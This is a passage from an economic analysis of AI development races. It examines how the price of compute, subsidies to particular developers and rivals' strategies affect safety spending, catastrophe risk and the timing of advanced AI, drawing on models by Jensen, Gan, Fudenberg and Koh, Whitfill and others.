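If only the price changes, s is the only term on the right-hand side that can change, and a higher s makes the ratio smaller. So a price change that makes developers safer must lower safety's share of their spending.

The share is a better guide when developers' motives change. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, another part of Jensen's online series, shows that identical developers choose more safety when a disaster would be worse for them. In the first worked case, raising d from 1 to 1.5 at the original price raises s from 4 to 4.7 and safety's share from 75% to 82%. To interpret a fall in the share, an observer would need to know whether compute had become cheaper or developers now cared less about disasters.

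This matters because people often set goals for safety as a share of resources. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives two examples. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on controlling superintelligent AI, spread over four years. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If the price of compute changed, a developer could go from meeting such a target to missing it, even while becoming safer.

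Requiring a fixed share of compute for safety doesn't determine the level of risk either. In Gan's race model, three laboratories start by using 5% of their compute for safety, 50% for capability research and the rest to serve customers. Requiring all three to use 25% for safety cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, but they also raise capability research to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The model probably exaggerates this response, because its laboratories earn nothing from serving customers. A real developer that depends on revenue couldn't shift its chips so freely.

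### Other ways in which compute could produce safety

Jensen and colleagues assume power laws, in which each exponent is the same at every scale. They chose this form because the measured performance of neural networks tends to follow it, but they had much less evidence for safety, from a few benchmarks. With power laws, θ is either above α/β at every price or below it at every price. But if θ rose as systems became more capable, cheaper compute could make a race safer for some years and then start to make it more dangerous. A test on today's systems wouldn't reveal where that change would come.

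In both of Gan's papers, how fast a laboratory learns about safety depends on the share of its compute that goes to safety research, not the absolute amount. Doubling all of a developer's compute would then improve performance without speeding up safety research. If s in Jensen and colleagues' model depended on the share too, the threshold would drop from α/β to zero, and more expensive compute would make the race safer for any positive θ. This would reverse the effect of the price in the first worked case.

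Gan also assumes that half of the safety learning at the baseline takes only time and needs no dedicated compute. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer that buys no safety compute is certain to cause a disaster. The model doesn't include time as a factor, so slower development can help only if it changes what developers buy.

Jensen and colleagues also left skilled people out of the equations, partly for simplicity and partly because a developer can add chips faster than researchers when prices change. That difference in speed is a good reason to expect developers to respond to the price of compute, but it doesn't show that extra compute is equally useful for safety and performance research. If a safety team has all the chips it can use but is short of researchers, α and the threshold are both close to zero, and cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous for almost any positive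 θ. If performance research is short of people instead, β is low, the threshold is high, and cheaper compute is more likely to help.

The model leaves out the compute used to serve customers, so a developer can add safety compute only by buying more or by taking it from performance. In Gan's paper on allocation, a developer can also take it from the chips that serve customers. The developer then reaches each level of capability on the same date as before, but has done more safety research by then. A real developer might use cheaper compute mainly to serve more customers, and both safety and performance would then change less than in the worked cases.

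### Compute that developers can't buy freely

The worked cases assume that developers can buy as much compute as they want at the going price. In a shortage, each developer may instead get a fixed number of chips, but the threshold is the same. If every developer receives X units and has to divide them between safety and performance, the ratio of Xs to Xp follows the same formula as before, and s depends on X through X^(α−θβ). More chips for everyone then have the same kind of effect as cheaper chips.

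Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also studied firms that divide fixed resources between speed and safety, but found a different threshold. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. A UChicago Harris article (2026) about the research explains that with few competitors, extra resources may allow firms to invest in safety alongside capability.

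In Jensen and colleagues' model, the threshold doesn't depend on the number of identical developers or on whether they buy their compute or are given it. The disagreement must therefore come from how the two models represent speed, safety and the rewards for them. To tell whether more compute would make a particular race safer, we need to know which model describes that race better, as well as α, β and θ.

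### Choices made once

Developers in Jensen and colleagues' model choose once, at the same time, so they can't respond to their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see each other's progress and change their speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. If one firm speeds up, the other can do the same, and the prospect of that response may be enough to deter the first.

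In this model, the firms race when getting ahead of safety poses little danger. When the danger is high, they pace themselves, holding back so that safety can keep up. In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Developing faster has no direct cost, so the model can't be used to estimate the effect of a change in the price of compute. But a shift from racing to pacing could change the risk by far more than the 2.7 percentage points in the first worked case. If a price change affected the firms' expectations of each other, a model with a single choice would leave out most of the effect.

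Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress for longer, because a firm that breaks away can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

### When the prize changes

Jensen and colleagues hold the prize fixed. If the prize instead grows with the winner's performance, cheaper compute makes winning more valuable, while the harm from a disaster may stay the same. This gives developers another reason to favour performance, but the effect can be small. Suppose the prize grows by 0.4% for each 1% of extra performance, as in the earlier example, and A is adjusted so that the first worked case again starts at a total safety of 64%. Halving the price of compute then raises total safety to 66.6%, almost the same as with a fixed prize. The difference is clearer when θ equals α/β, where the price has no effect if the prize is fixed. With the growing prize and d = 1, halving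 the price lowers total safety from 73.5% to about 72%.

A more serious problem arises when the prize grows for some other reason and drives up the price of compute. In the second worked case, if the prize doubles to $200 billion while a disaster still costs each developer $100 billion, and the supply of chips is fixed and only the racers buy them, the price of compute rises by 97% and total safety falls from 84.0% to 79.4%. If the price had instead doubled because of suppliers' costs, total safety would have risen to 84.7%. Because safety can rise or fall when compute becomes about twice as expensive, the high rents of 2026 are weak evidence of whether the race has become safer, even if θ is known to be above the threshold.

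Customers who are willing to pay for safety can also change the result. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a market in which competition leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profits, because each wants to outdo its rivals. Competition also lowers their profits, which leaves them less to invest. Developers in such a market are rewarded immediately for investing in safety, so less of the saving from cheaper compute would go to performance alone. But customers would have to be able to recognize a safe system, and they have less reason to pay to avoid a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

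### Developers that can't leave

The number of developers is also fixed, and none can drop out. In the first worked case, this keeps both developers in a race they expect to lose money on. At the original price, each has an expected gain of $32 billion from the prize, an expected loss of $36 billion from a disaster and costs of $12.8 billion, for an expected net loss of $16.8 billion.

Dropping out wouldn't help a developer if its rival carried on exactly as before. The developer would save its costs, but the rival would still have a 20% chance of causing a disaster, leaving the developer with an expected loss of $20 billion. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, too, firms may race even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris, a disaster would affect firms whether they took part or not.

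If one developer left and its rival knew, the rival could win with very little performance and put almost all its effort into safety. The developer that left would then lose much less than $16.8 billion. Each would prefer that the other leave, and a model with a fixed set of developers can't predict whether either will. Cheaper compute makes staying more attractive, because halving the price reduces each developer's expected loss to $12.8 billion. Cheaper compute could also bring in developers that had stayed out, and the risk they add could outweigh the 2.7-point gain in safety.

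## How the price of compute changes the speed of development

The model by Jensen and colleagues predicts how capable and how safe developers' systems will be, but not when they will arrive. Timing matters because a slower race may give safety research time to catch up. Economists began to link spending to arrival dates in the 1970s, when they studied firms racing to make a patentable invention.

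### Patent races

In *Market structure and innovation*, Loury (1979) models a race in which identical firms each invest once, at the start, and the first to succeed wins the whole prize. The date of success is random, but investing more raises a firm's rate of success, which is its chance of succeeding per unit of time as long as nobody has succeeded yet. A firm working alone with a rate of one-sixth per year would take six years on average to succeed. Two such firms have a combined rate of one-third per year, so the first success takes three years on average. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the combined rate.

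Suppose the rate is proportional to X^0.5, where X is the compute a developer buys, and nobody discounts the future. The race is then the earlier contest for a fixed prize, with timing added. Two developers competing for a $100 billion prize each spend $12.5 billion, whatever the price of compute. When the price halves, each buys twice as much compute and its rate rises by 41%. The expected wait falls by 29.3%, from three years to 2.1. If developers discount the future at 5% a year, each spends only 0.8% more when the price halves, because the prize comes sooner and is worth slightly more today, and the wait falls by 29.6%.

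In *Market structure and innovation* (1980), a reformulation of Loury's paper of the same title, Lee and Wilde assumed that firms pay as they go until one wins. This makes speed more sensitive to price than in Loury's model. Without discounting, each of the two developers expects to spend $16.7 billion over the whole race, whatever the price of compute. A lower price shortens the race, so they can spend more per year. If the expected wait is three years at the original price, each spends $5.6 billion a year. When the price halves, each spends $11.1 billion a year, which buys four times as much compute, and the expected wait falls to a year and a half. AI developers fall somewhere between the two cases, since they pay rent as they go but often under contracts that last for years.

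Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition can make research faster than is best for society, even when the invention is harmless. This can happen because part of what a firm gains by speeding up is a prize that its rival would otherwise have won.

These models leave out the lasting benefit of past research, which is important in AI. Doraszelski (2003) calls them memoryless because the knowledge a firm has built up doesn't affect its current chance of success. A firm that has done research for five years is no closer to success than one that has just started. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that such a contest isn't really a race, since no firm can pull ahead. But an AI developer builds each system on the last one, so compute that was cheap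 last year can still give it an advantage today.

### A race in which progress accumulates

The takeoff model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes this accumulation. It covers the period from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability rises from 0 to 1 over this period, at a speed that depends on two things:

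speed of progress = (productivity of research at the current capability) × (compute used for research)^0.5

Productivity rises with capability because AI helps with the research. By the end, the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. Because the exponent is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the compute to double its speed.

Each laboratory's compute doubles every six months. A laboratory that uses the baseline shares of its compute, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research, completes the period in 18 months. Progress is slow at first, and the second half of the capability scale takes only about three months. The 18-month figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the model doesn't test it.

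The arrival date is easy to work out because the total amount of research needed is fixed. Research capacity, the compute term in the equation, doubles every 12 months. By month T, a laboratory has therefore done

(2^(T/12) − 1) × 12/ln 2

months' worth of research at its starting capacity. For T = 18 this comes to 31.7, so a laboratory whose compute never grew would need 31.7 months.

A laboratory with half the compute at every date has 29% less capacity throughout and takes 22.1 months to do the same amount of research. Its stock of chips reaches each level six months later. If it did no research for the first six months, it would finish in month 24, so the research it does in that time saves it about two months.

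The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of compute. The last column uses a slower baseline of 36 months, which Gan also considers.

| Compute available | Months to finish, 18-month baseline | Months to finish, 36-month baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, doubling every 6 months | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| Twice as much at every date | 14.4 | 30.9 |
| Half as much at every date | 22.1 | 41.4 |
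| Half the growth rate, doubling every 12 months | 22.5 | 52.1 |
| No growth | 31.7 | 121.2 |

Doubling compute shortens the 18-month period by 20%, compared with 29% in the patent race. The effect is smaller because laboratories gain chips over time, so a slower laboratory has more chips when it reaches the later stages, which makes up for part of its delay. Without this growth, doubling compute would shorten the period by the same 29%.

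If spending stays the same, doubling the price corresponds to the row with half as much compute. But a price rise may not affect chips a laboratory already has under contract, so its first effect may be to slow the growth of compute. Suppose laboratories double their spending every year while the price of compute halves every year. Their compute then quadruples each year, as in the baseline. If the price stopped falling, compute would only double each year, and the takeoff would last 22.5 months. In a longer race, growth matters much more than the starting level. With the 36-month baseline, halving the growth rate causes a delay of 16 months, three times as long as the delay from halving the compute.

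### How racing laboratories could cancel the delay

These figures assume that laboratories keep using half their compute for capability research. A laboratory that lost half its compute could instead move chips from serving customers to capability research. If it raised the share for capability research to 95%, leaving 5% for safety, it would finish in 18.3 months, almost as soon as it would have without the loss.

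Whether it would do so depends on what Gan calls the racing hurdle, the smallest cut in risk that would make a racing laboratory accept one more month of delay. Gan measures risk by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. If the cumulative hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so the baseline probability of 75% corresponds to H = 1.39.

In the baseline with three laboratories, arriving a month later lowers a laboratory's expected payoff by 2.75%, of which 0.25% comes from discounting and 2.5% from worse odds of winning. Because its delay reduces only its own third of the industry's risk, the delay is worthwhile to it only if the same delay by all three would reduce cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 0.083. A reduction of that size would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

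If a rule delayed all three together, nobody's odds of winning would change and the whole industry's risk would fall. The hurdle would then be only 0.0025, and the takeoff would last 69 months.

The racing hurdle doesn't include compute. Compute affects the speed of development only through the amount used for research, which is total compute multiplied by the research share. So if total compute halved, racing laboratories would want to double their research share from 50% to 100% to keep that amount the same, and only the 5% reserved for safety would stop them. In this model, more expensive compute mostly reduces the compute left for customers and barely slows the race.

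The model overstates this effect, because its laboratories neither depend on revenue from customers nor pay for compute. The hurdle also depends partly on Gan's assumptions. Gan set how much a head start improves the odds of winning so that racing laboratories would put half their compute into research. Lowering the assumed probability of catastrophe from 75% to 25% reduces the hurdle from 0.083 to 0.017.

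### When a delay lowers the risk

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models two sources of danger. A laboratory runs a risk every month it holds a capability, since a dangerous system has more chances to cause harm the longer it exists. Advancing to a new capability carries a separate risk, which depends on how far the laboratory advances. Slower development adds to the first risk and leaves the second unchanged, so in this model a delay by itself makes a catastrophe more likely.

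A delay can still help if safety knowledge grows in the meantime, because that knowledge reduces both risks at every later level of capability. At the baseline safety share of 5%, knowledge grows fast enough to halve the danger at a given capability and speed of progress about every eight months. At the racing speed, a one-month delay lowers cumulative hazard by 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure.

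The importance of learning is clearest when all capability research stops for a year at the start of the takeoff. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 40% if safety research continues as usual, but rises to 75.7% if safety research stops too. The 40% depends on an assumption about the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured directly. Gan set it to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project about what regulation could achieve.

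The same question arises when compute becomes more expensive. If laboratories have half the compute at every date and don't change their research shares, the resulting four-month delay lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 66%. This assumes that safety research proceeds at its usual pace with half the chips, because in Gan's model that pace depends only on safety's share of compute. If halving the amount of compute instead slowed learning by 15%, as halving the share does, the probability would fall only to 74.6% by the same equations.

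Growing compute also makes it easier to catch up after a pause. In Gan's baseline, compute quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to follow the original schedule 12 months behind. It can use the rest for safety or customers. If compute only doubled each year, the laboratory would need a quarter. Slower growth in compute would delay the takeoff, but it would also leave fewer spare chips for safety research after a pause.

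### Forecasts for slower growth in compute

Gan's arrival dates come from a scenario, whereas *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from measured progress in the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

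In their model, the time horizon depends on the compute used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and further improvements get harder to find. If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same steady rate, the time horizon grows at a rate proportional to it. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months.

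This result depends partly on omitting human researchers from the equation for algorithms. When Whitfill and colleagues added a growing number of researchers to the equation, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

One forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. If the earlier trend had continued, AI would complete one-month tasks half the time by 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that milestone in 2033. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than on the earlier trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because developers do more of the work towards them after the slowdown has begun. The forecast also assumes that the amount of compute a dollar buys keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate, so a slower fall in the price of compute would lengthen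 the delays.

The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same training methods. A straight line on logarithmic axes fits the time horizons fairly well, but they level off somewhat for the largest models. If extra compute does bring diminishing returns, the delays get longer, from two years to seven for one-week tasks. Progress has also sped up. METR's more recent figures, cited in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), show the time horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023.

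The models by Gan and by Whitfill and colleagues differ most in what they predict would happen if compute stopped growing. In Gan's takeoff, the laboratory still finishes in 31.7 months because each advance in AI speeds up research. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, AI doesn't speed up research, and the growth rate of the time horizon falls towards zero. They say their forecast wouldn't apply if AI research began to accelerate through software alone.

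### Whether AI labour can replace research compute

AI systems can already do part of a researcher's work. If many such systems could make up for a shortage of compute for experiments, more expensive chips would slow development less. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions. If it is above one, abundant labour can largely make up for scarce compute.

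Suppose labour and compute each account for half of a developer's research costs, and the developer loses half its compute. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, research output falls by 27%, and the developer can recover the loss with 62% more labour. If the elasticity is zero, output falls by half, and adding labour does not raise it.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this pattern gives the elasticity of 2.58.

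But models also grew, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the newest model. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a laboratory could run, instead of measuring its compute, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. By this count, the cost of one experiment had risen faster than pay.

There are too few data to determine which is right: only 27 observations, one for each laboratory and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, which seems inconsistent with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't bias the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could if the true ratio changed over the decade.

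AI labour also runs on chips, so when the price of compute rises, AI researchers cost more to run unless software improves enough for each chip to do more work. Tadepalli examined whether such improvements could keep AI progress accelerating with a fixed amount of compute and no additional people. In this model, AI must become able to do new research tasks quickly enough, and the compute it needs for existing tasks must fall quickly enough. Each condition requires a measure of returns to exceed one. The central estimates are 3.45 for new tasks and only 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random, both conditions held in 49% of the draws.

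Tadepalli chose the ranges of inputs to cover the published estimates, so the 49% isn't the probability of an acceleration. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments, so it can't rule out the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reached a more cautious conclusion about present systems. They calculated that progress would accelerate on its own if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated the actual increase at 9% per point, based on Anthropic engineers' reports that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains.

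They also see signs that the effect is growing. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. AI labour is therefore becoming a real part of research, and the 2025 forecast leaves it out. If the effect passes 15%, more expensive compute could delay further acceleration without preventing it. Below that level, developers need more compute or people to keep progress from slowing, and the price of compute has a more lasting effect.

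### When rivals race and when they hold back

More expensive compute affects the speed of development by limiting what developers can do, and it may also change what they choose to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rival firms either race or go slowly enough for safety, which advances at its own steady rate, to keep up. A disaster would end both firms' profits.

The price of compute isn't in the model, but it can enter through the firms' maximum speed, which Fudenberg and Koh set to 1, if compute limits how fast firms can develop. Let M be that speed, G the speed of safety, and a and b the percentages by which one unit of capability raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's. If the risk of disaster is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety, the model has two cutoffs:

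- if the annual risk is below (M − G) × (a − b), the firms can't sustain permanent pacing, in which both advance only as fast as safety, and racing is an equilibrium;
- if the annual risk is above (M − G) × a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing both firms racing with both pacing. If both race, their profits grow faster by (M − G) × (a − b), but they accept the risk of disaster. The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. If the firm slows to the speed of safety for a while, it avoids the risk but gives up profit growth of (M − G) × a. This cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone falls behind its rival.

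For example, suppose a is 3%, b is 1%, safety advances by one unit a year, and the maximum speed is two. The cutoffs are then 2% and 3%. If the maximum speed is proportional to the square root of compute and spending doesn't change, halving the price raises that speed to 2.83. The table shows what happens if the annual risk of disaster is 2.5%.

| Price of compute | Maximum speed | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibrium at a risk of 2.5% |
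|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 2.83 | 3.7% | 5.5% | Racing |
| Unchanged | 2.00 | 2.0% | 3.0% | Racing or pacing |
| Doubled | 1.41 | 0.8% | 1.2% | Pacing |

A higher maximum speed favours racing because a firm that paces itself gives up more growth. Faster progress in safety has the opposite effect, but it fully offsets a higher maximum speed only if both speeds rise by the same absolute amount. If halving the price made safety progress 41% faster too, the gap between M and G would still grow from 1 to 1.41. The cutoffs would rise to 2.8% and 4.2%, and firms would again race. Safety would have to advance 83% faster to keep the gap at 1.

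The example shows the direction of the effect but not its likely size, since nobody has measured a, b or the annual risk for AI. It also assumes that the profit from each unit of capability stays the same when compute gets cheaper.

When the risk is between the cutoffs, firms' expectations of each other matter, so public statements could help them settle on pacing. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development to give safety time to catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. But if the risk is below the lower cutoff, each company would gain by breaking its word.

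When capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader may prefer to keep racing, because the danger would continue during the long pause needed for safety to catch up. If years of cheap compute have created such a gap, a later price rise might not persuade firms to pause.

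## What happens when rivals pay different prices

Developers in the models so far all pay the same price for compute. In practice a cloud company may give one developer a discount, as in Jensen and colleagues' example of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. A government may subsidise one developer or keep another from buying the best chips. A price gap directly changes what the favoured developer buys. Indirectly, it also puts the rival behind, and the rival may cut corners to keep up.

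### A discount for one developer

The earlier worked case, with θ = 1.5, a $100 billion prize and independent risks, shows both effects when one developer, the recipient, gets a discount and its rival still pays a price of 1.

| Price the recipient pays | Recipient's chance of winning | Recipient's s | Rival's s | Total safety σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 11.0 | 11.0 | 84.0% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 11.0 | 10.8 | 83.9% |
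| 0.25 | 62% | 11.3 | 10.8 | 84.1% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 12.2 | 11.2 | 84.9% |
| 0.01 | 81% | 17.4 | 13.9 | 88.2% |

A half-price deal makes this race very slightly more dangerous, nearly all because of how the rival responds. If the rival kept its spending the same, the recipient's s would stay at about 11 and total safety would barely change. But the deal lowers the rival's chance of winning to 44%, so the rival has less expected prize money to lose in a disaster. It therefore cuts its safety spending from $5.3 billion to $5.1 billion and spends slightly more on performance.

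If one developer gets a much larger discount, its rival has so little chance of winning that it also spends less on performance, and a weaker system is easier to make safe. The developer with the discount no longer needs all its cheap compute to stay ahead, so it can put more of it into safety.

Jensen and colleagues found the same pattern when they held one developer's price at 1 and lowered the other's. Unless θ was low, total safety first fell and then rose towards 100%. They concluded that, as long as developers lose something in a disaster, a large enough subsidy to one developer can raise total safety as high as desired. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen warns that a small advantage can be especially bad, because the laggard may still hope to catch up by trading safety for performance.

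In the last row of the table, the recipient needs a discount of about 99%, paying $4.6 billion for compute that would cost $461 billion at the full price. Whoever funds the discount pays more than four times the value of the prize, yet total safety reaches only 88.2%.

The conclusion also depends on the prize being a fixed size. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer strictly holds if developers value performance for its own sake. A developer with almost free compute and no serious rival might then keep improving performance instead of turning to safety.

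### A laggard that stays dangerous

Jensen and colleagues' general claim does not hold when risks are independent and θ = 0. In that case, total safety stays well below 100%, however cheap the recipient's compute becomes.

In equilibrium, a developer with a chance q of winning spends this much on safety:

r·Xs = ασ(q + d)/(1 + s).

As the recipient's price approaches zero, its own risk of causing a disaster vanishes and the laggard's q falls to zero. Total safety σ is then just the laggard's own chance of causing no disaster, s/(1 + s), so the condition becomes

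r·Xs = αd·s/(1 + s)².

With θ = 0 and α = 0.5, the laggard's safety is s = A·√Xs, which means that Xs = s²/A². Putting this into the condition gives

s(1 + s)² = dA²/(2r).

For A = 10, d = 1 and r = 1, the right-hand side is 50 and s is about 3.05. The laggard then has a 75.3% chance of causing no disaster, which is also the upper limit on total safety. The table shows total safety approaching this limit.

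| Price the recipient pays | Recipient's s | Laggard's s | Total safety σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.22 | 3.22 | 58.2% |
| 0.5 | 4.30 | 3.22 | 61.9% |
| 0.1 | 8.09 | 3.17 | 67.7% |
| 0.01 | 18.7 | 3.09 | 71.7% |
| Approaching 0 | No limit | 3.05 | 75.3% |

Even a small subsidy helps here, because higher performance doesn't make safety harder to achieve. But the laggard still pays full price for its safety work, and nothing the recipient buys can reduce the laggard's risk.

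If θ is above zero, the laggard can make its system almost harmless by stopping work on performance, because s is proportional to p^(−θ). At θ = 0.5, for example, cutting performance to 1% of its former level multiplies s by ten with the same safety compute. A laggard with almost no chance of winning gives up almost nothing by doing this, so it has no reason to risk the loss d. Its s therefore rises without limit, and total safety approaches 100%.

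Total safety also approaches 100% if only the winner can cause a disaster, even at θ = 0. The laggard may then be very unsafe, but its chance of winning approaches zero.

When θ is negative, a weaker system is harder to make safe. The laggard therefore can't avoid the risk by giving up on performance, and total safety again stops short of 100%.

The exception is odd because a developer whose system can do almost nothing still has a one-in-four chance of causing a disaster. In the example, this developer spends $9.3 billion on safety in a race it can't win. A real company would probably close the project, but developers in the model can't. The exception would matter more for a developer that already has a dangerous system and keeps it running after falling behind.

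### Helping the more productive developer

Developers may also differ in B, the performance they get from a given amount of compute. When β is 0.5, doubling B has the same effect as a 75% discount that applies only to compute used for performance. A developer with better algorithms therefore already has something like a price advantage, and a subsidy can widen or narrow the gap.

Jensen and colleagues compared subsidising the more productive of two developers with subsidising its rival. The more productive developer has twice the B of the other, and whichever developer is subsidised pays half price. If risks are independent, subsidising the more productive developer is less safe than subsidising its rival when θ is low, and safer when θ is high enough. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive developer is safer whenever θ is above −1, as it is in almost every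 plausible case.

Two examples with independent risks are consistent with this. The first row uses the constants from the θ = 0 example and the second uses those from the θ = 1.5 example, but with one developer's B doubled in both.

| θ | No subsidy | More productive developer pays half | Less productive developer pays half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 61.6% | 62.1% |
| 1.5 | 82.6% | 82.9% | 82.1% |

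Jensen and colleagues explain the result at low θ by the laggard's reaction. Both developers are willing to invest in safety, but a wider gap leads the laggard to cut back on it. In the first row, however, neither developer reacts much to a subsidy for the other. The less productive developer is the less safe of the two, so cheaper compute improves its odds of avoiding disaster by more.

At θ = 1.5 the reaction matters more. Subsidising the less productive developer brings it level with its rival, and as the rival tries to stay ahead, the rival's s drops from 9.3 to 8.9. Subsidising the more productive developer instead relieves that pressure, and its s rises from 9.3 to 9.7.

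Even when one developer is the better one to subsidise, giving no subsidy may be safer. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising only the more productive developer is the best option at moderately high values of θ. At even higher values, this is better than subsidising the other developer or both, but giving no subsidy is safer than all three. They tested these results numerically but did not prove them, as with their claim about α/β.

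### Two meanings of safety-conscious

The model supports subsidizing the developer that cares more about safety, but only under narrow conditions. The advice also depends on what "cares more" means.

A developer may be cautious because it thinks safety is hard to achieve, which in the model means it believes that A, the productivity of safety research, is low. Jensen and colleagues studied two developers for which A is 10. The cautious one knows this, and its rival believes that A is higher. The researchers found that subsidising the cautious developer is better for safety, whatever the other parameters, if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival is overconfident enough. If the rival is only moderately overconfident, subsidising the rival can be safer. With independent risks, subsidising the cautious developer isn't always safer, even if the rival is extremely overconfident.

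A developer may instead be cautious because a disaster would harm it more (a higher d). Jensen and colleagues found that in many such cases, subsidising the less cautious developer is better.

The next table gives an example of each meaning at θ = 0, where the subsidised developer pays half price. In the first two rows, one developer correctly believes that A is 10 and the other believes it is 100. In the last two rows, both developers know A, but d is 2 for one and 1 for the other.

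| Difference between developers | Who can cause a disaster | No subsidy | More cautious developer pays half | Less cautious developer pays half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about A | Both | 49.0% | 52.1% | 53.3% |
| Belief about A | Only the winner | 68.7% | 72.8% | 70.8% |
| Cost of disaster, d | Both | 61.1% | 64.2% | 65.0% |
| Cost of disaster, d | Only the winner | 76.8% | 79.8% | 79.4% |

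In the first row, without a subsidy, the overconfident developer thinks it has a 95% chance of causing no disaster, but the real chance is 66%. It can cause a disaster even if it loses, and it has more room to become safer than its careful rival, so subsidizing it does more good. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the careful developer has the added benefit of making the overconfident one less likely to win.

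The two meanings differ most in extreme cases. A developer that vastly overestimates A buys hardly any safety, because it believes a little is enough. The best policy may be to stop such a developer from winning, however much it fears a disaster. A developer with a low d doesn't make that mistake, and even at d = 0 it has a reason to buy safety, because a disaster would end its chance of the prize.

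However, a less worried developer is more likely to respond to competition by cutting safety. If a subsidy puts it ahead, it has less reason to cut safety, and its more worried rival won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. If the subsidy goes to the more worried developer instead, the less worried one may cut safety by more than its rival adds. The small advantage in the last row of the table can therefore reverse when only the winner can cause a disaster. In one of Jensen and colleagues' examples, helping the less worried developer was better at modestly high values of θ.

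A funder would find it hard to apply this advice, because a company that warns loudly about AI risk may believe that safety is difficult or may have more to lose, and its statements and safety budget may look the same either way. The model also covers only developers that want to win and value safety because a disaster would hurt them. Jensen and colleagues note that it doesn't apply to a developer that cares purely about safety.

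### When a laggard gives up

The indirect effect depends on whether a laggard still thinks it can win. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, studies this question using a model of two states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each state's knowledge grows at random, so the laggard may catch up. In every period, a state can wait and learn more or deploy a version of the technology. A more capable version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

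If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits unless it catches up. A laggard that is highly hostile and not too far behind will gamble on a dangerous version, because that is its only real chance of winning. The shared risk then falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might.

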